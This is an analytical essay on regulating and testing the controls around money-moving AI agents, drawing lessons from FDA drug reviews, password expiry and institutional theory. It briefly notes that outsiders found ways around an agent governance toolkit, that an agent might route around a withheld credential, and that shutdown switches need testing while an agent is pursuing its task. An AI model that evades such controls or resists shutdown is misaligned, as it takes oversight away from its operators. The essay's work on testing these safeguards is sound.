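Syntest, a hormone tablet for symptoms of the menopause, shows how long a case could last. According to Lachman Consultants' *After 50 Years, FDA Finalizes DESI Notice on Estrogen-Androgen Fixed-Combination Drug Products* (2026), Syntest's maker asked for a hearing in 2003. The FDA wrote in January 2011 to ask whether the company still wanted one, and wrote again in June 2025. The company withdrew its request six weeks after the second letter. In May 2026 the agency ruled that the product lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness. ModernAction's *Drugs for Human Use; Drug Efficacy Study Implementation*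 (2026) lists a notice from August that postponed the ruling's effective date for a second time.

While the case was open, the FDA wouldn't approve generic versions of these tablets, so the companies already selling them faced less competition than if the drug had passed. A few other cases are still unresolved. Karst (2016), in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, tracked down a list from August 2006 with 17 items. The FDA now lists five on its page *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, including one for amphetamines, and says these drugs may stay on the market in the meantime.

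### A public register of tests

A regulator that wanted better evidence about agents could start by fixing the two problems that weakened Local Law 144. Employers decided privately whether the law applied, and they could withhold bad results.

A regulator could require everyone who sells an agent that moves money to file an entry in a public register. The entry would list the agent's controls and their latest test, or state why the seller considers itself exempt. A missing entry would then clearly mean that the seller had broken the rule. New York has no central collection of audits, which is partly why 155 students had to search for them.

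To stop sellers from publishing only good results, the register should record each test before it starts, with the number of trials and the pass mark. If the result doesn't appear by a set date, the register should mark it overdue. A buyer who saw one good result and three overdue ones could then ask the seller about the missing results.

The regulator should also check the entries by rerunning a random sample of the tests, since DCWP's review of 32 companies suggests that a quick look at the paperwork isn't enough. Sellers will fear that a published failure will be used against them in court. Connecticut's rule suggests that letting courts count honest testing and prompt repairs in a company's favour would partly address this fear.

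A register could also make the FTC's approach more effective. Sellers who advertised a detection rate would have to link it to a registered test and state the false-alarm rate at the same setting. The agency could then check the claim in minutes instead of starting an investigation.

Harmonised standards could use the same results. A standard on human oversight might require the seller to slip harmless test cases among real ones and report the share that reviewers stopped. The presumption of conformity would then depend on that share, and could end when the seller changed the model or the approval screen.

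### Expiry dates for untested requirements

Governments will sometimes have to require a control before anyone has tested it. They could give each such requirement an expiry date, which the 1985 advice to make users change their passwords regularly lacked. The date might be three years away, and governments would renew the requirement only if a trial by then had shown a benefit.

The expiry should be automatic. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* discusses drugs that the FDA approves early, on provisional evidence. In some countries, such an approval ends automatically if the follow-up study is late or finds no benefit. In the United States, the FDA has to decide to withdraw it, often against opposition from the company and from patients. Congress considered automatic withdrawal in 2022 but left it out of the final law.

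A trial would usually be cheap compared with the requirement. Suppose a government makes companies get human approval for large payments, and 10,000 companies comply at €270 a month each, the cost estimated earlier for the invoice clerk. The requirement costs €2.7 million a month. A €500,000 trial would cost less than six days of the requirement.

An expiry date gives companies that dislike a requirement a reason to obstruct the trial and wait for the rule to lapse. The regulator should therefore commission the trial itself and require companies to take part. It should also be able to renew a requirement once after an inconclusive trial, if the requirement is cheap and the harm it addresses is serious. Fixed limits, such as withholding a credential from an agent, hardly need a trial.

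Rules against rare disasters are harder to handle this way. No trial will show within three years that a shutdown switch has prevented a catastrophe that might occur once in 50 years. Regulators could still require simulated tests of whether the switch works while an agent is trying to finish its task, and use the results to decide whether to renew the rule.

### Incident reports with a denominator

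The 1962 drug law also made manufacturers keep records of harmful side effects and report them promptly. The EU AI Act imposes a similar duty for serious incidents with high-risk systems. That duty probably doesn't cover an ordinary invoice agent, so regulators may never learn of a wrongful payment.

A useful report on an agent incident would cover what happened, how much money was lost and which controls were switched on. All companies, including those with no incidents, would also need to report how many actions their agents took. Suppose companies with an approval step report 30 wrongful payments out of 6 million in a year, and those without one report 40 out of 4 million. The rates are 5 and 10 per million, which suggest that the approval step prevents half of wrongful payments. The raw counts alone would suggest that it prevents only a quarter.

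Even then, the companies with an approval step might be more careful in other ways. A regulator could use the figures to decide which controls to test first in a proper trial. The figures would also leave out incidents that nobody notices, and a strict reporting deadline doesn't help with those if it starts only when the company discovers the problem.

### Compulsory testing of frontier developers

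Some proposals would go further and make outside testing compulsory for developers of the most capable models. In September 2025, the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require these developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying an advanced system, and fine those that didn't at least $1 million a day. Government institutes already test frontier models, but usually with the developer's agreement, so a developer can refuse or limit their access.

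One objection is that a fixed testing cost favours the largest companies, which can also afford to help write the tests. Another is that models could queue for testing, as cryptographic modules did, because a government laboratory would have to compete with developers for the few people who can test frontier models. A deadline would limit the delay, but testers would then have to let through models they hadn't finished examining.

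Deciding what counts as a failure is a more basic difficulty. Drug reviewers could ask whether a tablet relieved a particular symptom, but a frontier model has no fixed list of uses. Testers can measure specific dangers, such as whether a model can break into a company network, and a legislature could attach consequences to the results. The invoice company would learn something from such a test about what an attacker could do with the model, but not whether its own payment limit and approval step would stop a forged bill. A law on frontier testing would therefore not replace tests of the controls around each agent.

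## Why untested controls spread and stay

Testing the controls around an agent is feasible and often cheap, but companies and governments have mostly adopted the controls before testing them. The table compares seven such controls with drugs that American regulators approved before 1962, when companies didn't have to prove that a drug worked.

| Control | Author | Evidence at release | How it spread | First independent test of its effect | What changed afterwards |
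|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of ten agent risks (2025) | OWASP | Expert review, past incidents | Vendors mapped products to it | None known | Unknown |
| Agent Governance Toolkit (2026) | Microsoft | Software tests, 60 prompts | Free code, links to other tools | Outsiders found ways around it; effect on harm unknown | Microsoft published a list of gaps |
| Framework for agents (2026) | Singapore's IMDA | Current practice, no known trial | Voluntary official guidance | None known | Revised after company feedback |
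| Guardrail products | Many vendors | Mostly the makers' own tests | Sold alone or with firewalls and cloud services | First unknown; several comparisons by 2025 | Some vendors backed a testing framework |
| SOC 2 reports | American accountants' institute | Unknown | Customers ask for them | None known | Unknown |
| Password expiry (1985) | US Defense Department | A formula for guessing | Federal standard, default settings, audits | 2010 | NIST advised against it in 2017; some employers kept it |
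| Phishing lessons after a click | Employers and training companies | Unknown | Rules that require staff training | First unknown; large trials in 2022 and 2025 | Card-industry rules added phishing to required training |
| Drugs approved from 1938 to 1962 | Drug companies | Proof of safety only | Already on sale | Expert panels, 1966–69 | The FDA judged about a third ineffective |

The first three controls are at most a year old, so they can help explain how untested controls spread but not why they stay. All eight cases began with little or no evidence of effectiveness, so they can't show whether weak evidence helps a control spread or merely fails to stop it.

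The drugs differ from the other cases because a law required a regulator to act on bad results. That made the clean-up thorough, though it took more than two decades. NIST had no such duty and only one rule to change, and it took about 15 years to fully reject password expiry.

### Adopting a control to look responsible

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the structures improve the work. A company needs no-smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces them. An economic forecast can reassure investors even if no one at the company reads it, and if a plan fails, the manager can cite the forecast to show that they were prudent.

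A company that adopts a structure for this reason has little to gain from checking it closely. Meyer and Rowan expect the company to let its daily work depart from the structure, which they call decoupling, and to "minimize inspection and evaluation". Their example is hospitals that try to ignore information on cure rates.

Under this theory, organisations would avoid even a free evaluation. If the explanation were simply that tests cost too much, they would welcome a free one. Some evidently do, since UC San Diego Health let researchers test phishing training on its staff and UNC gave researchers its users' old passwords. But these two may be unusual, because organisations that turned researchers away would rarely appear in a published study.

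Decoupling describes what happens when a developer using Microsoft's toolkit forgets to load any rules and the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". It is a poor description of password expiry, because that rule affected everyone's daily work and people did change their passwords.

Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether such structures do more harm than good. They suggest that a shared commitment to the structure may lead people to act in good faith and make things work informally. If so, announcing an agent policy might make a company's employees more careful even if the policy's controls are weak, and a trial of one control at a time would miss that benefit.

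### Copying other organisations

*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983, reprinted 2000) explains why organisations in the same field come to resemble one another. Governments and other powerful bodies can force them to adopt the same practices. Managers who are unsure what to do imitate organisations that seem more successful or legitimate. Professionals also bring shared ideas of good practice from their training and networks.

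Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* describes one of the observations behind the theory. In the mid-19th century, local venues in New England offered both minstrel shows and readings from Shakespeare. Over time they standardised their programmes and separated popular entertainment from elite culture.

The three pressures should produce different patterns of adoption. Coercion should make adoption rise when a rule takes effect and fall when the rule is lifted. Imitation should be strongest where results are hard to judge. Professional norms should spread a practice through auditors and security managers, even without a rule.

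Phishing training is a good example of coercion, since American hospitals have to train their staff. Password expiry seems to have needed all three, since it was supported by a federal standard, widespread use in business and auditors. OWASP's list fits professional norms, because practitioners wrote it and others use it as a common vocabulary.

The theory fits guardrails less well because it is about adopters and explains little about sellers. A company that gets a filter with its firewall contract may not have copied anyone, since the seller made the choice easy. Meyer and Rowan come closer when they observe that powerful companies try to build their own procedures into public rules, as carmakers did when they tried to influence the legal standards for a satisfactory car. Zenity's role in the Agent Control Standard looks similar, although OWASP's adoption of the standard doesn't give it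 legal force.

Copying other organisations' controls can be sensible if those organisations did their own checks. Suppose a company's assessment of a control is right 70% of the time, and the control is as likely to work as not. If three companies assess it independently and all approve, the chance that it works is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%. If two of them copied the first, the chance is still 70%. A buyer who sees three well-known companies using the same guardrail usually can't tell whether each assessed it independently or some copied the others.

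### How judges came to accept company policies

Companies can also influence what counts as obeying the law. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar at Berkeley (not the Edelman who studied website seals), called this legal endogeneity. When a law is vague about what employers must do, they create policies, complaint procedures and compliance offices to signal that they take the law seriously. As these become common, lawyers and judges start to treat having them as a sign of compliance.

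*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly took the presence of the usual structures as evidence that an employer hadn't discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiff had little power, or when the case depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as the employer's intent.

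In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same cases to examine who won. They counted a judge as deferring only if the judge relied on a policy without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), an employee complained of harassment by her supervisor, but her employer's policy required her to report it to that supervisor first. The court acknowledged the problem but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

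Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred in this way, and the pattern was especially strong among liberal judges. The comparison can't show how many cases deference decided, because a judge who already favours the employer may cite its policy as support. The opinions also don't show which employers had discriminated.

Krieger and colleagues cite research in which some such structures worked. Hiring and promotion goals increased the number of women and minority managers when the company was accountable for the results, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. A judge who asked what a policy had achieved could therefore sometimes get an answer.

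Unlike the others, this theory predicts that companies adopt a practice first and the authorities accept it afterwards. Singapore included Microsoft's launch post in its reading list, which fits slightly, but a reading list isn't a legal ruling. Password expiry spread the other way, from government to companies. The FTC also asked Workado and Evolv for proof instead of accepting what was customary in their industries.

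The better test will come when a court has to decide whether a company took reasonable care with an agent. If the invoice company's agent pays a forged bill meant for a client, the company might offer its ISO certificate as evidence of care. Care, like intent, is hard to observe, so under Edelman's theory we would expect some judges to accept the certificate without asking how many forged bills the agent pays.

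### What it costs to stop

A company might keep a control that everyone there thinks is useless and that impresses no outsiders because of path dependence, in which earlier choices make later alternatives more expensive. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling relate the economist Brian Arthur's work on technological lock-in to "entrenchment", the difficulty of reshaping a technology once it is established.

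Suppose the invoice company promised 20 clients that a clerk approves every large payment, a step that costs €270 a month. If renegotiating each contract costs €500, dropping the step would cost €10,000. The company would need just over three years to recover that, so it could reasonably keep a useless control for that long. If all 20 contracts instead referred to one industry standard, a single change to the standard might remove most of the renegotiation cost.

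If this explanation is right, a control should last longest where the most other requirements depend on it, even if it has lost its prestige. Password expiry fits fairly well, because auditors marked down organisations that departed from it.

Path dependence can't explain why one university put all its staff on a 90-day password cycle as late as 2016, since it was making a new choice. Imitation or pressure from auditors would explain that better. Path dependence also explains little about Microsoft's toolkit so far, because a new version broke compatibility within two months of the launch and early users had to do some work even to keep using it.

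Outside requirements seem to be a better explanation than the wish to look responsible for why these controls stayed. They account for the phishing courses and much of the delay in dropping password expiry. Few rules yet require a particular product for agents, so sellers and uncertain buyers probably matter more there. A manager may also keep a weak control because it does some good, as password expiry did.

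### The case for adopting early

Waiting for a trial can be expensive. If a control would save the invoice company €4,800 a month, as in the earlier example, a two-year wait would lose the company about €115,000, minus the cost of the control. People who demand evidence should count that loss too.

Some controls also need little proof, such as withholding a credential that the agent doesn't need. Engineers have been restricting permissions in other software for decades.

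Using a control can produce evidence of whether it works, and if every company waits for another's results, nobody will collect any. Outsiders found gaps in Microsoft's toolkit because Microsoft had released it. Researchers can write realistic forgeries for a laboratory test, but they will struggle to reproduce how a clerk behaves after approving payments every working day for ten months.

The most general argument for acting early comes from David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology. In 1980 he described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him. If companies build their payment systems around agents with no logs and unlimited permissions, adding logs and permission limits later could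 mean rebuilding much of those systems.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act. The assumption about knowledge is doubtful for agents too. Collingridge himself thought people could avoid big mistakes by learning from similar past decisions. Nobody had tested approval screens for agents in 2020, but psychologists had shown 20 years earlier that people miss events when a computer fails to flag them.

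The dilemma also applies to the controls. An approval rule is easy to change while only one company is trying it, but much harder once auditors, contracts and software depend on it. Collingridge's remedies for technology are just as useful here. He favoured decisions whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. If the cost of correction was unknown, he preferred options with low fixed costs, and he wanted monitoring to continue after a technology had become established.

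He was wary of large schemes that take years to build and need specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle, because the consequences for society are severe if they turn out to be a mistake. A filter that a company can switch off in an afternoon carries less of this risk than a national certification system with its own accredited auditors. Certification may still be worthwhile, but a government should want better evidence before building such a system.

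Collingridge also worried about relying on a few experts. Genus and Stirling describe the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. The people who write a control may be the best available experts on it, but a review should include other people.

### Do parachutes need trials?

Doctors have similarly argued about when common sense is enough. In their satirical article *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, Smith and Pell (2003) searched for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They suggested that people either accept common sense "under exceptional circumstances" or volunteer for a trial in which some of them would jump without a parachute.

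*Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (Yeh et al., 2018) reports a trial in which 23 of the 92 aircraft passengers approached agreed to jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack. The aircraft were parked on the ground, so the parachute made no significant difference. A trial of an invoice filter would be just as uninformative if it used only forgeries that the agent already refuses. Yeh and colleagues nevertheless wrote in a post for the BMJ that randomisation is critical for the vast majority of modern therapies, since few are likely to work as well as parachutes.

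Many doctors have compared their own treatments to parachutes. *Most medical practices are not parachutes* (Hayes, Kaestner and colleagues, 2018) found 35 such claims among articles that cited Smith and Pell. Of the 16 practices with results from completed trials, six had a clear benefit, five failed and five had mixed results. *The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine* (Xu and Prasad, 2022) looked at 21 later claims. Of the 14 that researchers had tested, five held up, seven failed and two had mixed results.

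Together, 11 of the 30 claims with results had clear support. A few practices appear more than once, including stents for narrowed kidney arteries, which failed each time. The tested practices may also have been the more doubtful ones. Those without trials included mechanical ventilation for injured lungs, which few doctors would want to withhold from a control group. Still, the doctors making these claims were confident enough to compare the practices to parachutes, and their confidence poorly predicted the results.

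Hayes and colleagues give two reasons why parachutes are different. A fall has one cause of harm, while most diseases have several. A parachute also cuts the risk of death from near certainty to about one in 100,000 jumps. The largest benefit Hayes and colleagues could calculate came from a melanoma treatment that raised one-year survival from 42% to 73%. Somebody watching a handful of patients could easily miss even an improvement that large.

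Most agent controls have a mechanical part that is nearly certain to work and another part that is less certain because it depends on a person or a model.

| Control | Nearly certain | Needs a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld credential | The agent can't use it | Whether the agent finds another route |
| Limit on each payment | The software blocks larger payments | Whether fraudsters send several smaller bills |
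| Human approval | The payment waits | Whether the clerk recognises a forgery |
| Filter that blocks what it flags | Flagged text doesn't reach the agent | How many attacks and honest bills it flags |
| Password expiry | The old password stops working | Whether a thief can guess the new one |

This division explains how sensible people could be too confident about password expiry. They were right that a thief couldn't use an expired password, but they had less reason to be confident about what users would choose next, which the UNC study tested. A software test is enough for the middle column, provided the software is the version in use and every action passes through it. Testing the right-hand column requires people or models behaving as they do at work, and opponents who try to get around the control.

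### When it is reasonable to adopt first

Suppose a control costs S to install, C a month to run, and R to remove. It has probability p of working, in which case it prevents losses of B a month. A T-month trial will show whether it works. A company can adopt the control now and remove it if it fails the trial, or wait for the result.

During the trial, the company that adopts early gains T × (pB − C) on average. If the control fails, which has probability 1 − p, the company has also paid to install and remove something useless. Adopting first is therefore better on average when

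T × (pB − C) > (1 − p) × (S + R).

For example, a filter might cost €300 a month and have a 30% chance of working, in which case it would prevent losses of €2,000 a month. Over a 12-month trial, the expected net benefit of using it is €3,600. If the filter costs €2,000 to install and €1,000 to remove, the expected cost of installing and removing one that doesn't work is €2,100, so the company should adopt it now. If client contracts raise the cost of removal to €10,000, that expected cost rises to €8,400 and the company should wait.

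The running cost should include the cost of delaying genuine bills. A control can also do damage, so B may be negative. Smith and Pell mention hormone replacement therapy, which seemed to protect women's hearts in observational studies but increased the risk of heart disease in randomised trials. A company should also be cautious in estimating p, given how often doctors were wrong about treatments they likened to parachutes. Medical success rates don't transfer to software, but a vendor's confidence is a poor substitute for an estimate.

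The calculation assumes that somebody measures the result. The company should start measuring before it switches the control on, because afterwards it may have nothing to compare with. A gradual rollout makes the comparison easy. If the company has 12 offices, it can switch the control on in two each month, chosen by lot, and compare the offices that have it with those still waiting. It would need to plant test forgeries in both groups.

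It also assumes that the company will remove a control that fails. Setting a review date makes this more likely, especially if the company writes down beforehand what result would lead it to remove the control and who will decide. Without a review, the useless filter could run for another five years and cost €18,000, while removing it would cost €1,000.

By these standards, trying Microsoft's toolkit on one minor agent is reasonable if the company also records what the agent does without it, because the software is free and a developer can remove it. Singapore's framework also does fairly well, since it is voluntary and IMDA revised it within four months. Password expiry seemed to impose little burden in 1985, but it had no review date.

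A severe enough harm can justify adopting a control that is expensive and hard to reverse. A shutdown switch with a 1% chance of preventing a €100 million loss saves €1 million on average, so it is worth paying up to that much for it. But supporters who can choose both the probability and the size of the loss can justify almost any control this way, so they should publish their estimates before the decision and say what would change them.
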